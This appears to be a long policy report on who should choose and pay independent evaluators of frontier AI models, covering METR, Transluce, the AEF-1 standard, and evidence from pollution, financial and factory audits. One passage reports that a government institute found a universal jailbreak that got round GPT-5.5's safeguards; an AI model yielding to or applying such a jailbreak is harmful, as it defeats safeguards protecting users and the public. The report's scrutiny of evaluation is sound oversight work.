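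Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that each company has since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by 31 January 2027 to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also awkward, because management could choose the auditor in December and present the committee with a signed contract in January.

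*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for mandatory testing by government agencies, organizations they license, or both. Under his proposal, the government could block a model's release, or even its developer's internal use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. All frontier developers would also have to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees.

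Developers would lose the power to choose their evaluators if government agencies did the testing. If licensed organizations did it, developers would keep that power unless the agency picked from the list of licensees. Legislators would have to decide who picks, and that decision may matter more than the licensing standards.

| Rule or proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Status in early December 2026 |
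|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission | Presumably the Commission | In force |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Presumably the developer, if there is a fee | Voluntary |
| California SB 53 | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | Not specified | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Presumably the developer, from evaluators the state approves | Presumably the developer | Signed; register due by 2029 |
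| New York RAISE Act | The developer, if it wants an evaluator | Not specified | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |
| Amodei's principles | An agency does the testing or licenses others to do it | Unclear | Proposal |
| Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | Proposal |

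### Does the government know enough to choose?

Governments have a mixed record of judging AI. Raji and colleagues point out that America's standards institute tested facial recognition software for years without measuring how accuracy differed between demographic groups. It began measuring this only after outside researchers exposed the problem, and then found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as they misidentified white men. The task is also getting harder. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

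An authority can have others run the tests, however. The FCA hires specialists because it can't be an expert in everything it regulates. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways to develop evaluations, including by government alone, by government with contractors, and by third parties with grants. It also gives nine criteria for deciding who is best suited to develop each evaluation.

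The UK's AI Security Institute also shows that a government can recruit capable testers. *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (Transformer, 2026) reports that the institute needed only six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a method of getting round the model's safeguards on all kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final version before the release, and OpenAI had no duty to wait. The institute had plenty of expertise and didn't need OpenAI's money, but it lacked the FCA's legal powers.

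The shortage of evaluators would limit an authority's choice as much as a committee's. The authority could encourage new evaluators by promising them work, which a developer has less reason to do. But building a field as large as the FCA's would take years.

### Political pressure

A government may have its own reasons to prefer some evaluators. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials regard existing evaluators as too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI safety. An official who chose evaluators could use such concerns to select more independent ones, or to exclude people whose warnings were unwelcome.

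Appointments inside government can be political as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the American government. In April 2026 the Commerce Department reportedly dropped its choice to lead the centre, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, during the hiring process. The reason isn't clear, and the decision may have been a sensible precaution against conflicts of interest. But an evaluator that relied on the centre for work would have noticed how quickly such decisions could change.

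Secrecy makes such decisions difficult to challenge. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that the White House planned to share its rules for vetting new models only with selected companies. The public would be unable to tell whether officials had applied the rules fairly.

Supporters of public appointment usually reply that an agency independent of politicians should make the choice. This has become harder to arrange in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Partly for this reason, it wants private auditors to do the work and the clearinghouse to act as a neutral intermediary. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so it might face some of the same pressure.

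A simpler safeguard would be to limit officials' discretion. The authority could publish its criteria, accept any evaluator that met them and assign jobs by lottery. Officials could still manipulate the criteria, but they would have to do it in public and before they knew which evaluator would get which model.

### Delay and capture

A review that took 32 months, as Promontory's review of RBS did, would be useless for AI, where a developer may replace a model within a few months. Even a short competition to choose an evaluator could delay a launch, or the developer might launch without an evaluator.

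Most of this delay is avoidable. Promontory investigated years of past conduct, whereas an AI evaluator can prepare many of its tests before a model is ready. An authority could appoint an evaluator to each developer for, say, two years, so that the evaluator is already in place when a new model arrives. Like a safety committee, the authority would also need the power to delay a release until the tests are done.

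Capture happens more slowly, as a regulator comes to see things the way the industry does. Regulators and companies hire from the same small group of experts, and officials may hope for a better-paid job later. Promontory's founder, Eugene Ludwig, had run the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the agencies that ordered the foreclosure review and approved the consultants. It isn't improper for a former regulator to start a consultancy, but the example shows how closely connected the authority, the reviewer and the bank may be.

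The same is true of AI. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former government official who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An authority that excluded everyone with such a connection could run out of candidates.

A captured authority may be worse than a company that chooses its own evaluator, since people are more likely to trust an officially appointed evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, a developer facing a lawsuit might point to the government's evaluator, even if that evaluator had looked at only a few risks.

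Dividing the powers would make capture less damaging. One body could appoint the evaluator, and another could have the right to read the full report and publish whatever is safe to release. In the RBS case, the Treasury Committee eventually took the second role, but only after a leak and a long argument. An AI law could give a legislative committee the report on the same day as the regulator.

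## The view that evaluators should take no fee and disclose their ties

Under the fourth remedy, evaluators raise money from people other than the developer, keep control of what they publish, and disclose any ties that might make readers doubt them. This can start now because it depends mostly on the evaluators. A public authority, by contrast, can't appoint evaluators until a legislature gives it the power, and developers are releasing new models in the meantime.

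The hypothetical evaluator in the earlier example stood to lose $8 million in future fees by reporting bad news. An evaluator that charges nothing has no such fees to lose, but it might still lose free computing power or access, and its staff might hope for jobs at the developer. Supporters of this remedy rely on disclosure to deal with those interests.

METR, Transluce and the AI Evaluator Forum all support some version of this view, but only METR refuses fees altogether.

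### What the evaluators promise

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest in its assessments of companies where it can, and to disclose the rest in its reports. Under a test that Bak-Coleman quotes from METR's policy, staff should write down every potential conflict of the people working on an assessment, along with what those people contributed. They should then ask whether, if this account were published, a reasonable person outside METR would "have materially less trust in the assessment".

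This test doesn't require anyone to work out an evaluator's motives, and it can catch ties that no checklist mentions. It also accounts for each person's role, so a conflict matters more for the person who wrote the conclusions than for someone who fixed a server. Its weakness is that METR's own staff, who probably think well of their colleagues, have to guess what an outsider would think.

Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026, lets Transluce accept money from developers and their employees, including as payment for evaluations. Transluce must disclose that an evaluation was paid for and require the developer to do the same, including when the developer shows the results to a regulator. It has done no paid evaluations so far. It refuses any funding that would give the funder editorial control or put a line of research off limits. Staff can't evaluate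 a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, whether directly or through a spouse or dependant.

Transluce also publishes the share of its revenue that comes from developers' employees. In 2025, Anthropic employees personally donated 32% of its revenue and OpenAI employees donated 6%, all without restrictions. The companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce is assessing OpenAI after a year in which it received about five times as much from employees of OpenAI's main rival as from OpenAI's own employees. Its policy requires it to disclose such funding when it publishes findings about a particular system.

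The 38% probably underestimates how much Transluce gets from people with a stake in these companies, because the policy counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. It would leave out an outside investor, or a founder who had resigned a month before giving and kept all their shares.

The AI Evaluator Forum set out its position in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it when it appeared in September, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and, in a personal capacity, staff of METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The number has since passed 200, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

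The signatories want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. At a minimum, they say, frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluators or have other significant business with them, and evaluators shouldn't accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings. The letter doesn't rule out a flat fee. The signatories also want evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and funding they can count on even after an unflattering report.

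| | METR | Transluce | The Forum's letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee from the developer | Refuses | Would accept and disclose; none so far | Allows |
| Fee that depends on the findings | Refuses | No separate rule | Forbids |
| Donations from developers' employees | Refuses | Accepts, and publishes their share of revenue | No rule |
| Free computing power | Accepts and discloses | Accepts and discloses | No rule |

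Accenture is such a big customer of Anthropic that it would probably fail the letter's test even if it evaluated Anthropic's models for free. Goodfire is harder to judge. The letter's rule against ownership covers every frontier company, including the assessed developer's rivals, but leaves open whether a minority stake like Anthropic's in Goodfire counts as ownership.

Developers have adopted some of the same language. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the qualities an evaluator needs, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. It also names Accenture and METR as two of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture has made a large investment in the work and METR receives free tokens, so a rule like this needs to define "depend".

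### What AEF-1 forbids

The Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, published its AEF-1 standard nine months before the letter. The standard contains a few prohibitions and a longer list of things to disclose.

Its main prohibition, in section 2.2, is that the developer must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires them to disclose potential conflicts, and its checklist includes a competitor's equity stake and staff who also work for the developer. Under section 2.4, an evaluator with these ties isn't disqualified as long as it discloses them.

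AEF-1 also appears to allow fees. Transluce designed its policy, which allows paid evaluations, to be consistent with section 2.3. A fee would presumably break section 2.2 only if it made up enough of the evaluator's income to give the developer financial control. So readers can't conclude from an evaluation's compliance with AEF-1 that the evaluator worked for free.

### Job offers and former employers

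Bak-Coleman, a researcher and one of the Forum's sharpest critics, thinks AEF-1 is full of loopholes. It is about 19 pages long, while the policy that many medical journals follow is about one page. Nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI, and Bak-Coleman complains that it leaves out decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields.

Bak-Coleman invents an example in which the checklist's specific questions would reveal none of an evaluator's conflicts of interest. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister and sets up an evaluation group, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job.

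The main gap is that the employment question covers only current jobs. It misses people who have a pending job offer from the developer, have just left it, or used to consult for it. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman gives a real example of each. The most striking is from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. One of the evaluators was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time, but the checklist answer for simultaneous employment was "No".

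That answer was correct, and METR doesn't seem to have hidden the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source for them is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR deserves credit for telling readers more than AEF-1 required, but it is a flaw in AEF-1 that a less careful evaluator could have ticked "No" and disclosed nothing more.

Disclosing a possible job doesn't make it less tempting, and neither does refusing fees. If someone earning $300,000 a year moves to a job that pays four times as much, as in Bak-Coleman's story, they gain $900,000 a year, almost as much as the hypothetical evaluator's whole annual fee.

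Taking evaluators off an assessment when they are discussing a job with the developer would work better than disclosure, although a small team might lose the only member who understood a particular test. Developers could also promise not to hire anyone who had assessed them in the past year, like the cooling-off rule for company auditors. This would be hard on evaluators who want to change jobs, but no one would have to decide when an informal conversation had become a job interview.

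The other two examples concern past work for OpenAI. Luke Hewitt consulted for the company on the risk of AI persuading people, and OpenAI lists him as a contributor to its GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating how models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which assessed OpenAI and three other developers. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention Cunningham's recent employment at OpenAI.

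The AI Evaluator Forum cites both of these evaluations as early examples of groups adopting AEF-1. The evaluators with these gaps were therefore trying to follow the standard, so carelessness is a less likely explanation.

Neither example shows that a finding was wrong. A former employee may feel loyal to a developer, resent it or know where to look for problems. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. That is a good reason for evaluators to hire them, but it doesn't justify leaving their old jobs off the checklist, since adding them would take one sentence.

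Medicine has a useful compromise for experts with conflicts of interest. On panels that write American heart disease guidelines, a member with ties to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but can't vote on the related recommendations. An evaluator could similarly let a former OpenAI employee explain how OpenAI's systems work, but have someone else draw the conclusions about OpenAI.

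Bak-Coleman's last complaint about incentives is that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. It's hard to see how any disclosure could. Almost every evaluator would like more access, so nearly every report would include the same disclosure, which wouldn't help readers tell the evaluators apart.

### Donors who own shares in AI companies

Bak-Coleman looks at the Forum's twelve member organizations to support his complaint about donors who also invest in AI companies. He argues that these donors' charities help set up evaluators, and that staff move freely between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. For example, Page Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy before co-founding Guidelight, which Bak-Coleman includes among these groups. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer,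 was a founding adviser to Transluce.

METR's own list of supporters partly confirms this. METR thanks Longview's pooled funds and has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded that fund and supplies much of its money, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for the groups that checked BP and Shell. He expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. He thinks this misses the point, because the public has to be able to trust the whole arrangement. He suggests that, by METR's own test, a reasonable outsider might well trust it less.

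The comparison with oil is unfair in one way, because a donor's money, unlike a developer's fee, doesn't push the evaluator in an obvious direction. Donors who fear AI may prefer alarming reports, and a donor with shares in Anthropic could also welcome harsh findings about OpenAI. But readers who know that a bias may exist and can't tell its direction are no better off.

Researchers could look for such a bias by comparing an evaluator's reports on companies its donors own with its reports on those companies' rivals. They would first need better information about donors. METR names its donors but doesn't say how much each gave, and Transluce's policy gives percentages without names. Publishing both names and amounts, along with the largest donors' known holdings in AI companies, would answer much of Bak-Coleman's complaint.

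### Friends, staff and authority

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators such as METR and compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) replied that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too weak to fill that role.

METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises METR for disclosing this but argues that the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people under audit would generally have to step aside, and an accountant whose boss had done so might have to as well.

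Gyges also examines METR's indirect ties to Anthropic through its funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit work on AI, and its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

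METR's public list of supporters includes neither Coefficient nor RAND, although it ends by thanking "many others". METR has said that its independent funding helps keep its research accurate. That may be true, but a reader of the list can't see the funding route that Gyges describes. METR could easily add the original source of any large grant that comes through an intermediary.

METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that more than a small fraction of METR's staff work directly on evaluations, and concludes that METR couldn't even record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

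Gyges's point about authority is the hardest for supporters of this remedy to answer. A bank can't send its supervisors home, but METR has no power over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't withdraw, and neither donations nor disclosures can change that. However, METR describes its job as finding and publishing evidence so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions, and it doesn't claim to be a regulator. The complaint is therefore a fairer criticism of Amodei's comparison than of METR.

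Many supporters of the Forum's letter don't think voluntary rules are enough either. The signatories want such conditions codified and enforced, and they describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider oversight. One of them, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that companies' voluntary transparency was good but depended on their goodwill, which he didn't think was enough.

METR's published work may be its best answer to the charge that it is too friendly. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a survey of people using Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. Anthropic didn't end the relationship, and in October it gave a METR team much deeper access.

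The next month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But it also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a fully captured evaluator would be unlikely to have volunteered. These are only two reviews, though, and the second did endorse Anthropic's overall conclusion. We also don't know what METR would have written if its staff had known nobody at Anthropic.

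In a third review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions, though they made minor changes after its feedback. These terms gave the reviewers less than the full editorial control that the Forum's letter had called for a month earlier. The reviewers had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements, and expected different terms in future. In the November assessment, Anthropic could still redact confidential material, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so.

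Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. That would be a sensible addition to METR's policy, since someone outside METR would then judge what a reasonable outsider would think of those conflicts.

### What disclosure couldn't repair at FrontierMath

One case of late disclosure predates AEF-1. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it had commissioned from mathematicians and kept unpublished so that AI models couldn't learn the answers. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch's contract barred it from saying so until around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%.

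Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of its paper on the day of that announcement, but few people noticed until January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, then admitted that the group should have been more open and negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about OpenAI's support. He also revealed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions and had agreed only verbally not to train its models on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

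The disclosure helped, because readers could now treat the 25% with more caution and the criticism gave Epoch a strong reason to change its practice. Later that month Epoch said it was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI wouldn't receive. In April it ran its own test of the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, because the two tests used different versions of the problem set and may have used different amounts of computing power.

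But disclosure couldn't give the mathematicians back the chance to refuse, or show whether OpenAI had kept its promise about training. To check that promise, researchers needed someone other than OpenAI to run a test using problems whose answers OpenAI had never seen.

A ban on payments that depend on the findings wouldn't have prevented this, since there is no sign that OpenAI's payment depended on how o3 performed. The trouble came from the secrecy clause and from OpenAI's access to the answers. An evaluator that promises to disclose its ties therefore has to refuse contracts that would prevent it from doing so.

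Publishing the evidence can help readers more than disclosing the evaluator's ties. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. The evaluator's independence matters much more when outsiders can't check the evidence themselves.

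### Can donations pay for enough evaluation?

Donors have paid for much of the field so far, but demand for evaluations is growing fast. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. An article in Tech Policy Press calls philanthropic support "unpredictable and insufficient" for an evaluation system of the size it describes as necessary.

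Placing ten evaluators inside each of five developers would take 50 people, more than METR's entire staff. If each costs roughly $500,000 a year including overheads, the total is $25 million a year. Large foundations could afford that, although the $10 million that METR received through RAND would last less than five months. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend at least $400 million a year, which donors are unlikely to match for one developer, let alone five.

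Salaries could raise the cost a lot. METR advertises generous benefits and base salaries that compete with those of the top AI developers, but developers pay their researchers much of their compensation in shares, which a nonprofit can't offer. If evaluators had to match the full package, at perhaps $1.5 million a person, the same 50 people would cost $75 million a year. Some researchers will take less because they believe in the work, but others will leave for a developer after a few years, so low pay also makes the problem of job offers worse.

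Many of the people best able to fund evaluation made their money from AI. If Transluce had refused donations from developers' employees in 2025, as METR does, it would have lost 38% of its revenue, and its other supporters would have had to give 61% more to make up the difference. A rule against donors who hold shares in AI companies would exclude even more people. Evaluators may have to choose between growing quickly and satisfying critics like Bak-Coleman.

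The Tech Policy Press article proposes that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. No evaluator would then rely on a fee from the particular company it was assessing. However, the Forum is an association of developers, so they might still control the money together unless someone else ran the fund. METR, which has always refused funding from AI companies, would also have to decide whether money from the fund counted as such funding.

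## Does changing who chooses and pays change what is reported?

All four remedies assume that evaluators will report differently if someone else chooses or pays them. Researchers have tested this assumption with auditors. Some tried a common fund like the one described above with auditors who measure factory pollution. Others ran laboratory experiments in which they changed who hired or paid an auditor and recorded how often the auditor was too lenient.

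### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could cause heavy pollution to send its pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons and measures pollutants in the factory's waste water and chimney gases.

Auditors must renew their certification every two years, an audit firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator can strike off anyone who files a false report. Even so, before the trial, both auditors and plants said that a plant could buy a report for as little as $200 to $300. Plants paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around $800, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

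Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010 (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat, to the new system.

| | Usual system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
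| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | About $480 on average | $900 in the first year; $700 to $1,050 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Repeat measurements | A sample at the end of the second year, which didn't affect pay | 20% of readings in both years |

Staff from engineering colleges made the repeat measurements, called back-checks. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Auditors under the new system knew this might happen, but nobody told those under the usual system, so the back-checks of their work show what they did when they expected no one to check.

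Auditors under the usual system often falsified their reports. For soot and dust, they reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, while back-checks found that only 41% were. The auditors reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. Across all pollutants, they reported 85% of readings within the limit, compared with 56% in the back-checks.

The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, leaving a gap of around five points. The auditors still misreported some results, placing 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, where the back-checks found only 14%.

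In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was more willing to report a plant over the limit when the researchers had assigned it to that plant. Any tendency for better auditors to join the new system therefore can't explain the result.

Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the regulator was much more likely to act on extreme pollution. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in more than 70% of cases where pollution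 was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

### Which part of the package worked?

The new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid and how much, and whether anyone checked the work. In the second year it also rewarded accuracy. The study had too few plants to test each change separately, so Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each contributed to the improvement.

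The researchers argue that the parts depended on each other. Plants that could still choose their auditors would look for lenient ones even if a central pool paid. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and make up the readings, or share the money with the plant. Back-checks would have less effect if auditors still needed a reputation for leniency to get hired. An auditor picked at random couldn't do the job properly if the fee didn't cover the cost of testing.

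There is some evidence that the bonus for accuracy raised reported pollution. Reported pollution under the new system had been gradually falling as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. Reports under the usual system showed no such jump. The timing suggests that the bonus had an effect, though something else could have changed at the same moment. The bonus can't explain all of the higher reporting, since auditors under the new system were already reporting higher pollution in the first year.

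Weaker evidence suggests that back-checks improve accuracy. Late in the trial, audit firms that had recently had their work checked became more accurate at plants under the usual system too, perhaps because they realized that someone might check them there as well.

The trial can't show what would have happened if someone else had chosen the auditor but the plant had still paid, as in the second and third remedies. It is better evidence for the Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse, which would both choose and pay the evaluators, but the back-checks may have caused much of the change in reporting.

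Duflo and colleagues estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They stress that these figures are tentative.

### Experiments that changed who hires the auditor

In a laboratory, researchers can change who hires the auditor and keep everything else the same. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran experimental markets that varied who could hire and fire the auditor. They could also measure directly how often auditors violated their independence, which is rarely possible in real life. When investors held this power instead of managers, auditors violated their independence in a significantly smaller share of their decisions. Further analysis suggested that fewer violations also made the market as a whole better off, so investors weren't simply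 gaining at managers' expense.

Mayhew and Pike's experiment is the closest thing to a test of the Sarbanes-Oxley approach, but it let investors, rather than directors, choose the auditor. Investors lose money when they rely on a false report, so they have a good reason to want a strict auditor. Directors on a safety committee have a weaker reason, since their company may profit from a lenient report. The experiment therefore supports letting the people who rely on a report choose the evaluator more than it supports letting directors choose for them.

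In *Realigning Auditors' Accountability*, Mayhew, Obermire and Hurley (2018) instead had an independent third party choose the auditors, and told auditors that they were working on investors' behalf. Audit quality rose significantly, even though the third party hired at random and so gave auditors no reward for good work. When the researchers made accurate auditors more likely to be hired, quality rose again. These results give some support to assigning evaluators by lottery, and suggest that weighting the lottery by past accuracy might work better still. But either the new employer or the message could have caused the first improvement, because the study introduced both at once. It would be very easy to include the same message in an evaluator's contract.

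*Auditor Hiring Control* (2023), a working paper, reports an experiment with highly experienced auditors that gives some evidence to the contrary. Auditors saw management as more powerful when it controlled the hiring. Surprisingly, those who saw management as more powerful were also more willing to challenge it. Perhaps they became more watchful when they thought nobody else could restrain the executives. This result links two attitudes and doesn't show that management control improves audits, but it suggests that experienced professionals may react to pressure differently from what theorists expect.

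### Separating the choice from the payment

Unlike these experiments, the one in Pensamiento and Valdés's *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits* separates choosing an auditor from paying one. Social audits check whether suppliers, such as clothing factories, treat workers properly and meet other standards of responsible behaviour. In the experiment, volunteers with an average age of about 20 played firms and auditors for six rounds.

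Each firm was secretly good or bad. The auditor looked at a set of plates, some of them damaged, which gave an uncertain clue, and then reported the firm as one or the other. The firm earned more from a favourable report. A nonprofit gained tokens if the report was right and lost some if it was wrong, so leniency could hurt someone outside the deal. The auditor always received a fee of 60 tokens, but its source varied:

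- the firm chose the auditor and paid the fee;
- the firm paid an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random;
- the researchers assigned the auditor and also supplied the fee.

Firms that could choose their auditor saw each auditor's record beforehand and used it to decide. In the first of two studies, the first firm picked an auditor in 65% of cases if that auditor had given favourable reports more than 80% of the time, against 34% to 42% for stricter auditors. Being picked first saved an auditor 50 tokens in that study and 25 in the second. A wrong report carried only a 5% chance of a 25-token fine.

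| Share of reports that were favourable | Firm chose and paid | Firm only paid | Firm did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 74% | 60% | 64% |
| Second study | 69% | 64% | 62% |
| Second study, when the firm was probably bad | 42% | 20% | 21% |

In the first study, auditors were clearly more lenient when the firm both chose and paid them, but not when it only paid them. In the second study, where leniency was worth less, the overall differences could easily have been due to chance. The difference was statistically significant only when the evidence against the firm was strong (less than a one in three chance that it was good), which is also when a lenient report does the most harm.

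The volunteers didn't give a favourable report to every firm that could choose its auditor, as an auditor who cared only about tokens would have. This suggests that many of them cared about accuracy or about the nonprofit.

The auditors don't seem to have fooled themselves, either. Those the firm had chosen were no more likely to believe the firm was good, but they were more likely to say so. Pensamiento and Valdés think some felt they owed the firm a favour. This differs from the "moral seduction" that Moore and colleagues describe, in which people believe their own slanted judgments. Counting damaged plates may leave little room for self-deception, but an evaluator deciding whether a model's odd behaviour amounts to scheming has much more.

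For AI, these results favour the second and third remedies over a ban on developer payment. A developer's payment may do little harm if someone else picks the evaluator. But Pensamiento and Valdés didn't test what happens when a firm chooses an auditor without paying. METR is roughly in that position when a developer invites it to do an assessment, and so is Transluce in its OpenAI pilot. If auditors are lenient because they are grateful for being chosen, refusing the fee might not help much.

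### Factory inspections and drug trials

Data from real social audits are less reassuring about payment. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Raji and colleagues cite it for its finding that auditors were more lenient on return visits. Auditors also reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand buying its goods did, or about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5. That reduction was twice as large as the one from including someone who had inspected the factory before.

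One company conducted all the audits, so factories can't have produced this result by switching to a more lenient firm. Short and colleagues also compared each factory with itself over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain it either. Factories may have chosen their own auditor in a small share of cases, but excluding those cases barely changed the results. Payment therefore seems to have had some effect even when the factory probably didn't choose the auditor.

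However, nobody assigned the payer at random. The brands usually decided who would pay, and they may have asked factories to pay when conditions were better, although people at the auditing company said violation rates didn't drive the decision. Some factories may really have had fewer violations, and there were no back-checks to test this.

If the effect is real, it could differ from the laboratory result because a factory that pays is a customer, which can complain about the audit or give the auditing company other work. The laboratory volunteers met new firms in every round and had nothing else to sell. Harvard Business School's summary of a wider review by Short and Toffel lists direct payment among five conditions that go with more lenient monitoring. The others are a long relationship, a chance to sell other services, more competition and poor training. Accenture already meets the first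 two of these four in its dealings with Anthropic, at least in prospect.

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. In 2017, Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical research, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 50% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the sponsored ones would.

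| Outcome | Sponsored studies compared with others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product found to work | 1.27 times as likely | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
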